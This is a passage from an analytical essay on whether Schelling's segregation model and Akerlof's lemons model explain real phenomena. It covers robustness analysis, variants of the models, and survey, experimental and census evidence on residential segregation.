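Mäki concludes that Schelling isolated a possible mechanism. Reutlinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking whether there is any way to interpret the model's false assumptions so that it explains actual segregation. They start from the common view that the assumptions of an explanation must be at least approximately true. Schelling's residents know the color of everyone around them and can move whenever they are dissatisfied, and their income and education make no difference. Reutlinger and colleagues consider three ways of dealing with such assumptions:

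- Modelers could replace them with truer ones, but they have no confirmed theory of segregation to guide the corrections.
- One could interpret them as correctly stating that the missing factors are irrelevant. This is doubtful for Schelling's model, because income and education may well affect where people live.
- One could take the model to describe how a city is disposed to behave in the absence of other causes. In a real city, however, other causes are present. Physicists often have laws for combining causes, but nobody has such laws for preferences, incomes and bank policies.

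Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that Schelling's model is an autonomous toy model that explains only how something is possible. They also accept that researchers can make an autonomous model more realistic by adjusting it to data. One of their examples is Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's model, in which people have no characteristic except how much money they hold. Two people meet, pool their money and divide it at random, so a pair with 30 and 70 units might leave with 20 and 80. After many such meetings, the distribution of money resembles the distribution of incomes in many real economies. Later modelers let each person save part of their money before the exchange, which improved the fit. Even so, Reutlinger and colleagues don't think the original model and the evidence for it show whether the cause in the model is the right one.

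Reutlinger and colleagues also point out that realism can make a model harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, based on data about actual residents. It is much more realistic than Schelling's board, but they doubt that a researcher could grasp how it works as a whole. On their account, a researcher needs that grasp to understand the phenomenon through the model.

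In 2020, the philosopher James Nguyen argued for a more ambitious view of toy models, including Schelling's and Akerlof's. He agrees that we shouldn't transfer the checkerboard result directly to Chicago, but he interprets the model as supporting the claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have even weak preferences about their neighbors' color. A smoker is susceptible to lung cancer in the same sense, even if he never gets it. Such claims can be true even when other causes interfere, so Nguyen doesn't think we need laws for combining the causes. The corresponding claim for Akerlof would be that a market is susceptible to losing its better goods if sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Nguyen thinks the models he discusses plausibly explain how things actually happen.

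Nguyen's interpretation removes one objection, because a claim about susceptibility can be true even if almost everything else about the board is false. But a susceptibility explains an event only if it helped cause it. If an arsonist burns down a house with faulty wiring, the house was susceptible to an electrical fire, but the wiring doesn't explain the fire. Similarly, mild preferences could make Chicago susceptible to segregation even if the banks caused its segregation. In Verreault-Julien's notation, *p* and *q* would then both be true, but "*p* because *q*" would be false, leaving only "possibly (*p* because *q*)".

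Nguyen could therefore be right that Chicago is susceptible to segregation, and Reutlinger and colleagues could be right that the model doesn't explain the city's actual segregation. Nguyen's weaker claim still requires the inductive step, because someone has to judge that what happens on the board would also tend to happen among people with mortgages and jobs. That judgment requires the kind of background knowledge that Sjölin Wirling asked for.

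To decide whether Schelling's checkerboard model explains a particular city's segregation, an investigator would have to find out whether residents had the preferences the model assumes, whether they moved because of them, and whether the city would have been less segregated if they hadn't. She might not need a general law for how causes combine, because evidence that few people acted on their preferences would rule out the model's explanation however the other causes worked.

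Comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened can mislead a researcher if there were two sufficient causes. If faulty wiring and an arsonist each start a fire that would have destroyed the house, removing either one would not have saved it, but both fires were real. Likewise, if exclusion alone would have divided a city, taking away residents' preferences about their neighbors might leave it just as segregated, even though thousands of families did move because of those preferences. The researcher would then learn more from records of who moved and why than from an estimate of how segregated the city would have been without the preferences.

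The answer depends on such records, so it may differ between cities. Nguyen is right that a simple model can explain something actual. But we can't tell from the checkerboard alone which cities' segregation it explains, and on this point Reutlinger and colleagues have the stronger argument.

Akerlof's model may be easier to test in this way, because it is sometimes possible to remove the cause, which is that sellers know more than buyers. Suppose a state requires an independent inspection of every used car and publishes the results, so that buyers know as much as sellers. If owners then start selling good cars they had previously kept, their private knowledge was probably one reason those cars had not been for sale. If nothing changes, perhaps the owners never knew much more than the buyers, or perhaps guarantees and dealers' reputations had already solved the problem.

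## Whether the results survive changes in the assumptions

Inspection results and sales records take a long time to collect. An investigator can first check whether a model's result depends on an arbitrary choice its author made, by changing that choice and deriving the result again. Philosophers and modelers call a result robust if it still holds after such changes. If Schelling's coins separated only on a square grid, investigators would have little reason to look for the same process in Chicago.

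### What a robustness check can show

Theoretical economists spend much of their time deriving known results from slightly different assumptions. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, defend this practice by dividing a model's assumptions into three kinds, all of which appear in the checkerboard:

- Substantial assumptions describe the cause under study. Schelling's residents move when too few of their neighbors are like them.
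- Galilean assumptions remove other causes. Nobody on the board is too poor to move, and no lender turns anyone away.
- Tractability assumptions make the result possible to derive. The board is a grid of squares, and a resident has at most eight neighbors.

Tractability assumptions are the main reason for checking robustness. They are usually false, and often a modeler can only replace them with other false assumptions. For example, Paul Krugman's model of economic geography has two identical regions, and industry gathers in one of them if transport is cheap enough. Krugman represented transport costs by assuming that part of every shipment melts away like an iceberg. Other economists later made transport costs linear and changed the formula for consumers' tastes, and industry still gathered in one region. Since the two assumptions about transport are false in different ways, it is less likely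 that either falsehood produced the result. The biologist Richard Levins summed up this idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that if every model in a set is false, their agreement may reflect something they share rather than a fact about the world. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that people can trust some parts of a model more than others. For example, someone may have no confidence in Schelling's grid but be fairly sure that people avoid being outnumbered. If she learns that the result doesn't depend on the grid, she has a better reason to think this preference can produce segregation.

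Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) argue in *Buyer beware* that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, which they consider a method of discovery, not confirmation. They argue that all versions of a model share some false assumptions, and that the versions are rarely independent because modelers take their alternatives from the same toolbox. If ten modelers all let discontented residents move for free, their agreement is no evidence about cities where moving is expensive. In a note, they add that intervening in a real system and seeing the predicted effect can give us good reason to believe a causal claim, but the robustness of the model then plays no part in confirming it.

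Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer that no model could pass a test that required removing every falsehood. By that standard, a physicist who used a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant would not be representing gravity at all. They agree that trying a couple of alternative assumptions from the same set of modeling tools doesn't provide independent evidence. They think confidence in a result should grow gradually as different modelers, including some who try to break it, try different assumptions. They say robustness analysis makes sense only when the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic.

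Changing the board in Schelling's model can show whether segregation depends on the board, but not whether people in Chicago have the preference the model assumes or can afford to act on it.

*Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) argues, in reply to critics of robustness checks, that a check can achieve more when the alternatives cover all the possibilities. Akerlof assumes that buyers are indifferent to risk, for example, and the only alternatives are that they dislike it or enjoy it. In his main example, indifferent buyers think the cars on offer at a price *p* are worth 0.75*p* on average, so they buy nothing. Buyers who dislike risk would value those cars even less. The market therefore collapses unless buyers enjoy risk enough to pay a third more than the average car is worth to them, and we don't need to know which of the other attitudes they actually have.

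### Residents who prefer mixed neighborhoods

The most surprising variants of Schelling's model change the substantial assumption. In *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, Zhang (2004) gave every resident a preference for living among equal numbers of blacks and whites. His board has no vacant squares, so residents move by trading places, and one can pay the other to agree. A resident's satisfaction rises steadily until half of his neighbors belong to his own group, then falls more slowly than it rose, so he would rather be surrounded by his own group than by the other one.

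Suppose each resident has eight neighbors and the scale is as follows:

| Like neighbors | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 8.5 | 4 |

A white resident and a black resident live in different neighborhoods, and each has three neighbors of their own race, one short of the ideal four. If they trade places, each will have five, which is one too many but still scores a point higher than three. The trade also moves both neighborhoods, which were already slightly unbalanced, further from an even mix. The movers have no reason to consider how this harms their neighbors.

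The reverse trade would leave each of them a point worse off, so it is less likely to happen. A white resident in an area that is 80% white would like to move to one that is 60% white, but the black resident who trades places with him would move from an area that is 40% black to one that is 20% black. The black resident loses more than the white one gains, so no payment can satisfy both.

Zhang proves that this holds in general. Let *n* be half the number of neighbors, *M* the satisfaction of living entirely among one's own group, and zero the satisfaction of living entirely among the other. When two residents trade places, then

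joint gain = (*M*/2*n*) × (fall in the number of neighboring black–white pairs).

In the example, *M* and *n* are both 4 and the number of mixed pairs falls by 4, so the joint gain is 2. Trades that raise joint satisfaction always reduce contact between the groups. Residents in Zhang's model sometimes make trades that lower their joint satisfaction. If these trades are rare enough, the board will in the long run almost always be in one of the arrangements with the fewest mixed pairs.

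Segregation in this model comes from the difference in how residents feel about the two extremes, however much they like an even mix. The satisfaction of living in an evenly mixed area does not appear in the formula, so people could value integration twice as much and the board would still segregate. If *M* were zero, meaning residents disliked the two extremes equally, no trade would change their joint satisfaction and nothing would push them apart.

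*Digital Morphogenesis via Schelling Segregation* (Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye, 2013) reports that Pancs and Vriend (2007) also produced segregation among residents who actively prefer integration. Such results extend Schelling's point about motives, because his residents neither wanted segregation nor objected to it, while Zhang's would all prefer to avoid it.

### Smooth preferences

Schelling's residents switch from content to discontent at a sharp threshold. The sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare reported in 2006 that a model with smoothly varying preferences produced far less segregation. If they were right, Schelling's result might come from the sharp threshold, which few real people are likely to have. Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy published a correction in 2009, and Bruch and Mare replied.

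Other work shows that segregation doesn't require a sharp threshold. In Zhang's model, satisfaction changes by small steps with each additional neighbor. *Segregation That No One Seeks* (Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg 2012) cites both Zhang's paper and Pancs and Vriend's as evidence that Schelling's result survives without the threshold. It also lists Bruch and Mare's article among the studies that support the result, though it mentions their criticism of the model's dependence on thresholds.

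What matters in Zhang's model is how strongly color influences people's moves. He assumes that residents also care about other features of a home, which he treats as random. A number *β* sets the importance of color relative to these features, and the probability that two residents trade places is

1/(1 + e^(−*β* × joint gain)).

For the trade in the example, with a joint gain of 2, the probability is about 55% if *β* is 0.1 and 98% if *β* is 2. If *β* is zero, every trade has an even chance and the board stays randomly mixed. Two modelers could therefore both use smooth preferences and get very different amounts of segregation. To apply either result to a city, an investigator would need to know how much people's moves depend on their neighbors' color compared with rent, schools or commuting.

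### Residents who want to be in the minority

Muldoon and colleagues went further than Zhang. They put 498 residents of three types, 166 of each, on a 35-by-35 grid whose opposite edges join. A resident is content only if his own type makes up no more than a third of the people he can see. Otherwise he walks up to ten squares in a random direction and settles there if the square is free. They ran the model 100 times for each of 48 vision ranges, from the adjacent squares to slightly more than the whole grid.

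If residents could see less than 4.5 squares, only very small, short-lived clusters formed. With longer vision, residents of the same type gathered in larger and larger clusters. Segregation decreased again when they could see almost everyone. It disappeared when they could see the whole grid, because everyone then counted 166 people of each type, which is exactly a third, so nobody wanted to move.

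A resident who can see an intermediate distance can be in the minority among the people he sees and still have only his own type next door. If he can see eight squares in every direction, he sees about 80 people on average, and he will be content in a solid cluster of 20 of his own type as long as few others of that type live within sight. Muldoon and colleagues attribute the segregation to residents of the same type having similar information.

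They doubt that any actual population has such preferences. But their model is still useful because it produces segregation even though Schelling's explanation no longer applies. The cause in their model is very different from his, so someone who sees a segregated city has yet another possible cause to consider.

### Thresholds at which the board stays mixed

Sugden thought that most of the simplifying assumptions in both models could change without affecting the general result. He was fairly confident, for instance, that Schelling's coins would also separate on a board of triangles or hexagons. He also wrote that segregated neighborhoods eventually develop on the checkerboard as long as the share of unlike neighbors people will tolerate is below 100%.

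When the threshold is very low, Schelling's board stays about as mixed as it started. With a threshold of 10%, a resident who has any neighbors needs only one of his own kind, since one out of eight is already 12.5%. If 30% of the squares are empty and the two groups are equally large, only about 3% of residents away from the edges start out with neighbors but none like themselves. When such a resident leaves, nobody loses a like neighbor, because he had none. His arrival elsewhere can upset only someone who had no neighbors before, which is very rare, so one move almost never leads to another.

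Boke and colleagues looked for the thresholds at which segregation begins and ends under 54 sets of rules. They changed how residents search for a new home, what they will accept, how many places they look at before giving up and whether several people can share a square. Most of their simulations use a board of about 10,000 squares, on which residents consider everyone within ten squares. The results fall into a few patterns:

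| As the threshold rises | Sets of rules |
|---|---|
| The board never becomes segregated | 10 |
| It becomes segregated above a certain threshold | 14 |
| It becomes segregated above one threshold but stays mixed above a second, higher one | 20 |
| The pattern depends on how far residents tend to search | 10 |

These counts are not probabilities, because Boke and colleagues chose which rules to include. But they contradict two earlier statements. Muldoon and colleagues wrote that every Schelling-like model they knew of had produced segregation, and Barmpalias and colleagues said the same of all the versions anyone had considered.

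In the 14 sets where segregation begins once and doesn't end, it usually begins at a threshold between 0.35 and 0.5. The exact threshold depends on details that might seem unimportant. If residents move to the nearest place that satisfies them, segregation begins at about 0.45 on a half-empty board. If they search the whole board at random, it begins at about 0.35, because each mover can upset a neighborhood far from his old one.

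The results also depend on the size of the neighborhood. A resident who can see ten squares on a half-empty board has about 157 neighbors. In a random arrangement, his share of like neighbors is typically within four percentage points of 50%, so hardly anyone has less than 35%. With only four neighbors, a typical deviation is 25 points, and many residents are badly outnumbered by chance. This helps explain why the threshold is as low as about 0.3 under Schelling's own rules. Fossett and Waren (2005), in *Overlooked implications of ethnic preferences for residential segregation in agent-based models*, also studied how large an area households consider. They found that modest preferences can have significant effects on segregation "under certain conditions", and disputed part of Laurie and Jaggi's earlier claim about the effects of a wider view.

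At very high thresholds, a board can stay mixed because people demand too much. If residents want 80% of their neighbors to be like them and will move only to a place that offers this, they find no such place on a large mixed board and stay where they are. If they move to any vacant square regardless of who lives nearby, they keep moving and never settle into separate areas. The board does segregate if residents accept any place that brings them closer to their goal. Boke and colleagues consider this rule more realistic, which seems right, because someone who wants 80% and has 40% would presumably welcome 60%. But under the first two rules, Sugden's statement is also false at very high thresholds.

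Boke and colleagues also measured segregation with several other statistics, including a measure of cluster size that Gauvin and colleagues introduced in 2009. They found the same patterns, so the patterns don't depend on one choice of statistic.

### Proofs on a line

Mathematicians and computer scientists have obtained exact results by putting the residents on a ring, which is a row without ends. Barmpalias and colleagues assign each resident to one of two groups by a coin toss. Everyone considers the *w* people on either side and himself, and wants at least a certain share of those 2*w* + 1 people to belong to his group. At each step, two discontented residents from different groups trade places if neither will have fewer like neighbors. For large neighborhoods on a much larger ring, the outcome depends on the threshold:

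| Threshold | Almost certain outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.353 | Hardly anyone ever moves |
| Between about 0.353 and 0.5 | Most residents are in very long blocks, whose length grows exponentially with *w* |
| Exactly 0.5 | Most blocks are no longer than a modest multiple of *w*² |
| Above 0.5 | Each group forms one solid block |

Below the lowest of these thresholds, there are many stretches of residents that no sequence of trades can break up. With *w* = 60 and a threshold of 0.3, a resident needs 37 people of his group in his neighborhood, including himself, to be content. If 37 of 61 consecutive residents belong to one group, those 37 are all in one another's neighborhoods and will always be content. Such stretches can stop a chain of moves before it spreads.

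The result for exactly one-half comes from Brandt, Immorlica, Kamath and Kleinberg (2012). Block length depends on how far people look, not on how many people there are. A ring ten times as long would have about ten times as many blocks of roughly the same length, so the groups would be separated locally but mixed on a larger scale.

Barmpalias and colleagues also prove that blocks become shorter as the threshold rises from 0.353 toward 0.5, so people who demand more neighbors like themselves end up less segregated. This is plausibly because fewer residents are discontented at the start when the threshold is lower, so a block that begins around one of them can grow much longer before it meets another. The result is compatible with Schelling's finding that segregation on the board rises steeply between 35% and 50%, because his neighborhoods are small and the theorems are about large ones.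 Given this result, one can't assume that stronger preferences always produce more segregation.

Zhang's proof seems to conflict with the one for a threshold of one-half, because his residents end up as separate as the board allows. The main difference is that his residents occasionally make trades that leave them worse off. These mistakes let the population escape arrangements where everybody would otherwise stay put. But if mistakes are very rare, an escape may take longer than any city has existed. His theorem describes where the process spends its time in the long run and doesn't show how a city would look after fifty years.

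A narrower version of Schelling's claim survives these tests, though the claim that any preference at all is enough does not. Residents who would accept being a local minority can still divide a board if they insist that about 35% to 50% of their neighbors be like them, or as little as 30% when they consider only the squares around them. This holds under many rules for how they move, but not all. Segregation also arises in Zhang's model, which has no threshold, if people dislike being surrounded by the other group more than being surrounded by their own.

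All these versions, however, assume that residents are free to act on their preferences, and on this point Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's criticism is justified.

### How much of the lemons result survives?

Complete collapse in Akerlof's market depends on how common good cars are, but not on buyers' attitude to risk, unless they strongly prefer it. Akerlof assumed that every quality was equally common to keep the algebra simple, but the collapse requires this or a similar assumption. Suppose quality still runs from 0 to 2 and buyers still value every car 50% more than its owner does, but the share of cars with a quality below *x* is now (*x*/2)³, so that only one car in eight is in the worse half of the range. At a price *p* of 2 or less, the average quality on offer is 0.75*p*, which is worth 1.125*p* to buyers. They therefore bid the price up until every owner is willing to sell, and all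 the cars sell at 2.25.

A market with adverse selection can also have several equilibria, as the economist Charles Wilson showed in 1980. Autor's cars are an easy example. A good car is worth $2,000 to buyers and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to buyers and $800 to its owner. If 30% of cars are lemons, a random car is worth $1,700 to buyers, and all the cars can sell at that price. But if the price is $1,000, only lemons are for sale, and buyers pay exactly what a lemon is worth to them. The number of sales is very different at the two prices, even though the cars, preferences and information are the same.

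The outcome may depend on who sets the price. A buyer in the second market who offered $1,650 would attract owners of both kinds of car and gain $50 on average. The low price therefore won't last if buyers can make such offers, though it may if everyone takes the going price as given. Akerlof's main example doesn't have this problem, because any offer attracts cars worth, on average, only three-quarters of it.

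### Better-informed sellers and more trade

Sugden reads Akerlof's proof as showing, roughly, that more unequal information reduces trade when everything else is as in the model. He thinks Akerlof had in mind a much broader "lemons principle", perhaps that it does so in all markets, other things being equal.

Akerlof compares only two cases, one in which owners know the exact quality of their cars and one in which they know no more than buyers. We can construct cases between these by dividing the quality range from 0 to 2 into *k* equal parts and assuming that an owner knows only which part his car is in. If the cars in the lowest *m* parts are for sale, they are worth 1.5*m*/*k* on average to buyers. Owners of cars in the best of those parts value them at (2*m* − 1)/*k*. They will sell only if 1.5*m* is at least 2*m* − 1, so *m* can't be more than 2.

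| Parts that owners can distinguish | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of cars that can sell | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 2% |

As owners' knowledge becomes more precise in this way, trade shrinks toward zero. Sugden's narrow statement therefore holds for these intermediate cases as well as the two Akerlof compared.

Better-informed sellers do not always mean less trade, as the economist Jonathan Levin showed in 2001. An invented market with equal numbers of poor, middling and excellent cars illustrates this. The cars are worth $900, $1,000 and $3,200 to their owners, and 20% more to buyers. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, and they compete until the price equals what the cars on offer are worth to them on average.

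| What an owner knows about his car | Price | Cars sold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,040 | All |
| Whether it is poor | $1,080 | Poor |
| Exactly which kind it is | $1,140 | Poor and middling |

In the second row, an owner who knows only that his car isn't poor values it at $2,100 on average, since it may be excellent. A random car is worth only $2,040 to buyers, so he keeps his. In the third row, owners of middling cars have learned that their cars are not excellent. They are now willing to sell for $1,000, so sales double, even though the gap in knowledge has widened because buyers know as little as before.

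More precise information can therefore reduce or increase trade. It lets owners of excellent cars hold out for more, which makes buyers more suspicious of the rest. Other owners learn that they have nothing special to hold out for. This second effect cannot increase trade in Akerlof's market, at least in the cases in the table above, but it can elsewhere.

One general comparison survives. If every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner, buyers have enough money and nobody minds risk, then all the cars can sell when both sides know only the average. Giving the owners private knowledge can't increase trade, but it may leave trade unchanged, reduce it or end it. Once sellers already know more than buyers, as they do in most real markets, we can't tell from the model whether giving sellers still more knowledge would reduce sales.

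## What studies of real segregation found

Researchers have used surveys, experiments and census records to ask whether people have the preferences Schelling assumed, whether those preferences lead real people to separate, and how much of the segregation in cities they explain. A yes to one question does not settle the others, because people may have the preferences but rarely act on them, or may act on them in a city that banks and landlords have already divided.

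### What people say they want

In a 1976 survey published in 1978, the sociologist Reynolds Farley and his colleagues showed residents of the Detroit area drawings of 15-house neighborhoods with different numbers of black and white families. *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* (Clark and Fossett, 2008) reports that black respondents generally preferred neighborhoods that were half black and half white, while white respondents generally preferred ones that were nearly all white. When five of the 15 families were black, 41% of white respondents said they would try to move out and 73% said they would not move in. When Farley repeated the questions in 1992, these figures had fallen to 29% and 59%.

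The geographer William Clark's *Residential segregation in American cities* (1986) collects similar surveys from elsewhere. In one of them, a national survey from 1978, 85% of black respondents chose a neighborhood that was half black and half white. Only 36% of whites did, while 63% wanted one that was mostly or entirely white. Some respondents said the racial mix made no difference to them, and these are the people most likely to keep a mixed neighborhood mixed. Clark distributed them among the other answers, so his percentages don't show how many there were.

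A favorite mixture is not the same as a threshold, since someone who would most like an even mix may stay put when his group falls to a fifth. Surveys of whites in Kansas City and Cincinnati came closer to what Schelling's model requires by asking at what point they would try to leave:

| If the neighborhood became | Kansas City whites who would try to move | Cincinnati whites who would try to move |
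|---|---|---|
| 20% black | 11% | 8% |
| 30% black | 25% | 14% |
| 50% black | 47% | 36% |
| 70% black | 63% | 53% |

Many of the whites in these surveys had preferences too strong to call mild. A quarter of those in Kansas City said they would try to leave a neighborhood that was still 70% white, a much stronger preference than Schelling's checkerboard model needs to produce segregation. But more than a third said they would stay even if 70% of their neighbors were black. Real residents' limits therefore vary widely, as in Schelling's bounded-neighborhood model, rather than being the same for everyone, as on his checkerboard.

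In *Residential preferences and neighborhood racial segregation* (1991), Clark compared survey answers with the tolerance schedules that Schelling had invented for his bounded-neighborhood model. The real curves had a different shape, but Clark concluded that they also made stable mixed neighborhoods unlikely. In later interviews in Los Angeles, people filled in an ideal neighborhood around their own home. Clark and Fossett counted how many wanted at least three of the eight adjacent households to belong to their own group, and found 60% of blacks, 66% of Hispanics, 72% of whites and 75% of Asians did. Three out of eight is within the range of thresholds at which many versions of Schelling's checkerboard model become segregated, although these people were describing their ideal neighborhood, not the point at which they would move.

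The surveys do not show where the preferences come from. In his reply to Clark, *Residential segregation in American cities* (1988), the economist George Galster describes a study of Detroit in 1976. It found that black residents had reasonably accurate ideas of what suburban houses cost. Fear of discrimination and of hostile white neighbors seemed to keep them out of the suburbs much more than ignorance did. A black family that wants an evenly mixed neighborhood may therefore want protection from hostility more than the company of other black families.

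Clark and Fossett reply that the origin of a preference makes no difference to the pattern it produces. That is true in a simulation, where the preference is fixed, but in a real city a preference that comes from fear could change once the danger has gone. An investigator who attributes such a preference to "choice" also mistakes an effect of white hostility for an alternative explanation.

### Students on a board, and households in a computer

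Even if people have such preferences, it is unclear whether they would separate as Schelling's coins do. Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms* (2015) with 399 students aged 16 to 19 in 20 Swedish school classes. Each student used a tablet to move a yellow or blue marker around a six-by-six grid on a shared screen. Players' scores depended on the percentage of their neighbors who shared their color, and only the final score counted. Each game lasted two minutes, or less if everyone stopped moving. Every class played under four scoring rules in random order, and nobody mentioned segregation until the games were over.

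| Game | What earned a high score | What the students did | Compared with simulated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Enough neighbors of one's own color, as in Schelling's model | Formed two separate groups in 17 of 20 classes | Slightly more segregated |
| Diverse | A mixture of colors | Stayed well mixed | About the same |
| Same and Diverse | A mixture, but with one's own color better than the other | Mostly stayed well mixed | Much less segregated |
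| Same or Different | Either grouping by color or alternating colors | Mostly failed to settle on either | More segregated, with lower scores |

The first game supports Schelling's model, because real people who needed enough neighbors of their own color did separate, usually in under 30 seconds. But the students coordinated, which the residents in Schelling's model never do. They shouted instructions, such as telling the blues to go left and the yellows right, and it soon became obvious which side belonged to which color. The game therefore shows that the incentive can separate people, but it is weaker evidence that a chain of independent moves does so.

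The game called Same and Diverse is closest to Zhang's model, in which residents who like an even mix end up segregated. Simulated players in this game also separated by color. A few occupied the border between the colors, where the mixture was ideal, and the others stayed among their own color because no available move would improve their score. The students, however, moved whenever their score was less than perfect, often to a worse position and apparently at random. When Tsvetkova and colleagues programmed the simulated players to move this way, the results came much closer to what the students had done.

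The students could keep moving because each move was free. A family that has to sell a house to move will more often settle for second best, as the simulated players did, so the experiment does not refute Zhang's result for cities. But it does show that the result depends on how people search as well as on what they want. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that real segregation takes longer, covers larger areas and involves much higher costs, but they object to earlier claims that teaching people to value diversity would be useless or harmful.

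The experimenters had assigned preferences to real students, whereas Clark and Fossett gave simulated households preferences like those in surveys. Their city has three groups of nearly equal size, and each household gives equal weight to the quality of its housing, the income of its neighbors and the share of its own group among the 40 or so nearest homes. No landlord or lender excludes anyone. When households wanted 20% of their neighbors to be like them, segregation stayed low, since a neighborhood with the same mixture as the city satisfied everybody. When they wanted 40%, segregation rose quickly to a high level, because a group that makes up a third of the city can't be 40% of every neighborhood.

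The same arithmetic explains why a taste for integration can lead to a high segregation score. Suppose a city has 20 black and 80 white households, and every black household lives in a neighborhood that is half black, the mixture most black respondents said they wanted. Those neighborhoods contain 20 of the white households, and the other 60 live in entirely white areas. Researchers often measure segregation with the dissimilarity index, the percentage of either group that would have to move to make every neighborhood match the city's overall mixture. Here the index is 75, a high level of segregation, because 15 of the 20 black households would have to move into the white areas.

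Clark and Fossett conclude that preferences have "the logical capacity" to combine with differences in income and produce high segregation. This is a claim about possibility, but it is better supported than Schelling's because the simulated preferences are modeled on answers people gave.

### Neighborhoods that tip

Census records show what residents did, though not why. The economists David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein (2008) used records from 1970 to 2000 for census tracts, areas of a few thousand people each. For each city, they looked for a minority share beyond which the growth of the white population suddenly dropped. If whites respond to one another's departures, two tracts with nearly the same minority share, one just below this critical point and one just above it, could develop very differently. The economists found such a break in most cities, usually when minorities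 made up between 5% and 20% of residents. The break came at a higher minority share in cities where whites expressed more tolerant attitudes.

This is the best evidence that something like Schelling's tipping happens in real neighborhoods. It is less favorable to the claim about mild preferences, because whites still made up at least 80% of the residents in a tract at the tipping point. Schelling had warned that a neighborhood can tip before the typical resident reaches his limit, so the tipping point does not measure what the average white resident would accept. But together with the surveys, it suggests that the whites who left first wanted a large majority.

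William Easterly (2009) used tract data from the same three decades and found that the data mostly did not fit Schelling's model. If mixed neighborhoods are unstable, whites should leave them faster than they leave neighborhoods that are almost entirely white. Easterly instead found more white flight from neighborhoods that had started with a high share of whites. The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different things. Card and his colleagues looked for a sudden change in white population growth at a minority share that could differ from city to city, while Easterly tested whether mixed neighborhoods go on to lose their whites. White population growth can drop abruptly when the minority share reaches 10%, even if the neighborhood never becomes entirely nonwhite. Many tracts may also have lost white residents for reasons unrelated to race.

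Other economists have measured how whites responded when black families arrived. Leah Boustan (2010) studied northern cities during the Great Migration from the rural South. Whites might have been leaving anyway, so she used economic conditions in the South to predict how many migrants each city would receive. Her best estimate is that each black arrival led to 2.7 white departures. Allison Shertzer and Randall Walsh (2019) used a similar strategy for neighborhoods in the early twentieth century. They attribute 34% of the rise in segregation in the 1910s and 50% in the 1920s to whites leaving as blacks moved in.

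These are estimates of a large, actual cause, and they show that chains of individual moves happen in real cities as well as on Schelling's checkerboard. But Shertzer and Walsh measured departures, not the strength of the feelings behind them, and the racial attitudes of most white Americans in 1920 were much stronger than a slight wish not to be outnumbered. Their result supports the part of Schelling's explanation in which individual moves divide a city without any central plan, but not the claim that made the model famous, that the people who move need only mild preferences.

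### Exclusion, credit, zoning and income

David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jacob Vigdor (1999) used house prices to distinguish individual choice from organized exclusion in American cities between 1890 and 1990. If whites act together to keep black families out of most neighborhoods, black families compete for the few homes open to them and pay more for comparable housing. If black families can live where they like and whites simply prefer white neighbors, whites pay extra to live in white areas. Prices and attitudes in the middle of the century fitted exclusion. By 1990 whites were paying more, which fitted what Cutler and his colleagues called decentralized racism.

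So the causes of segregation may differ from decade to decade, and a survey of a divided neighborhood's present residents may not explain how the division began. White residents in 1990 might have kept a city divided by paying more to live near other white people, even though their grandparents had divided it with covenants that forbade sales to black buyers.

Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder (2021) studied government maps from the 1930s that graded neighborhoods by lending risk and marked the lowest grade in red. The worst-graded neighborhoods were often already poor and black, so comparing them directly with better-graded ones would exaggerate the effect of the maps. Aaronson and his colleagues instead compared areas on either side of the boundaries and adjusted for differences that predated the maps. They concluded that the maps increased segregation in later decades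 and lowered home ownership, house values and rents. They reached broadly similar conclusions when they compared cities just above and just below the population at which the government made a map.

These results don't exclude Schelling's process. A bad grade on the map could have made loans scarce, which lowered prices and changed who moved in. White residents who disliked the change could then have left. A study of the map's total effect would include this whole chain of moves.

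Zoning can separate racial groups without mentioning race, by forbidding cheaper kinds of housing. Jonathan Rothwell and Douglas Massey (2009) found that metropolitan areas with stricter limits on housing density were more segregated, and that such limits slowed desegregation. Zoning can have this effect only if the groups differ in what they can afford, but income differences alone seem to explain little of the segregation. Galster cites Scott McKinney and Ann Schnare's estimate for 64 metropolitan areas that adjusting for income would reduce segregation by less than 10% on average.

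The most direct evidence of discrimination comes from audits, in which matched black and white testers ask about the same housing. In 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran an audit in 40 metropolitan areas. Agents gave better information about available homes to white testers more often than to black testers, by 15 percentage points in sales and 27 in rentals. Smaller audits of rental housing in the 1980s found discrimination against black testers at rates ranging from 14% of tests in Cleveland Heights to 90% in Bakersfield, California.

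An audit measures how often agents discriminate, but not how much segregation results. To estimate that, Galster compared the 40 areas in the government audit, allowing for income, job locations and other differences. Areas with statistically significant discrimination in both sales and rentals were 24% to 36% more segregated than the rest. Yet differences in discrimination explained only 3% to 6% of the differences in segregation between areas. Discrimination could still be a major cause of segregation, because this percentage depends on how much discrimination varies between areas. If agents discriminated equally in every area, discrimination would explain none of the differences, even if it had caused all the segregation in each area.

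### Clark, Galster and shares that exceed 100%

Clark's 1986 article, which began as testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights, shows how a possible cause can displace an actual one in an explanation of segregation. Clark argued that segregation has several causes and drew on surveys and simulations as well as theory. He accurately cited Schelling only for showing "in some hypothetical situations" that mild preferences can produce extreme segregation. But he inferred that even the most zealous enforcement of open-housing laws would not integrate neighborhoods quickly, and concluded that the present effect of private discrimination "cannot be very noticeable".

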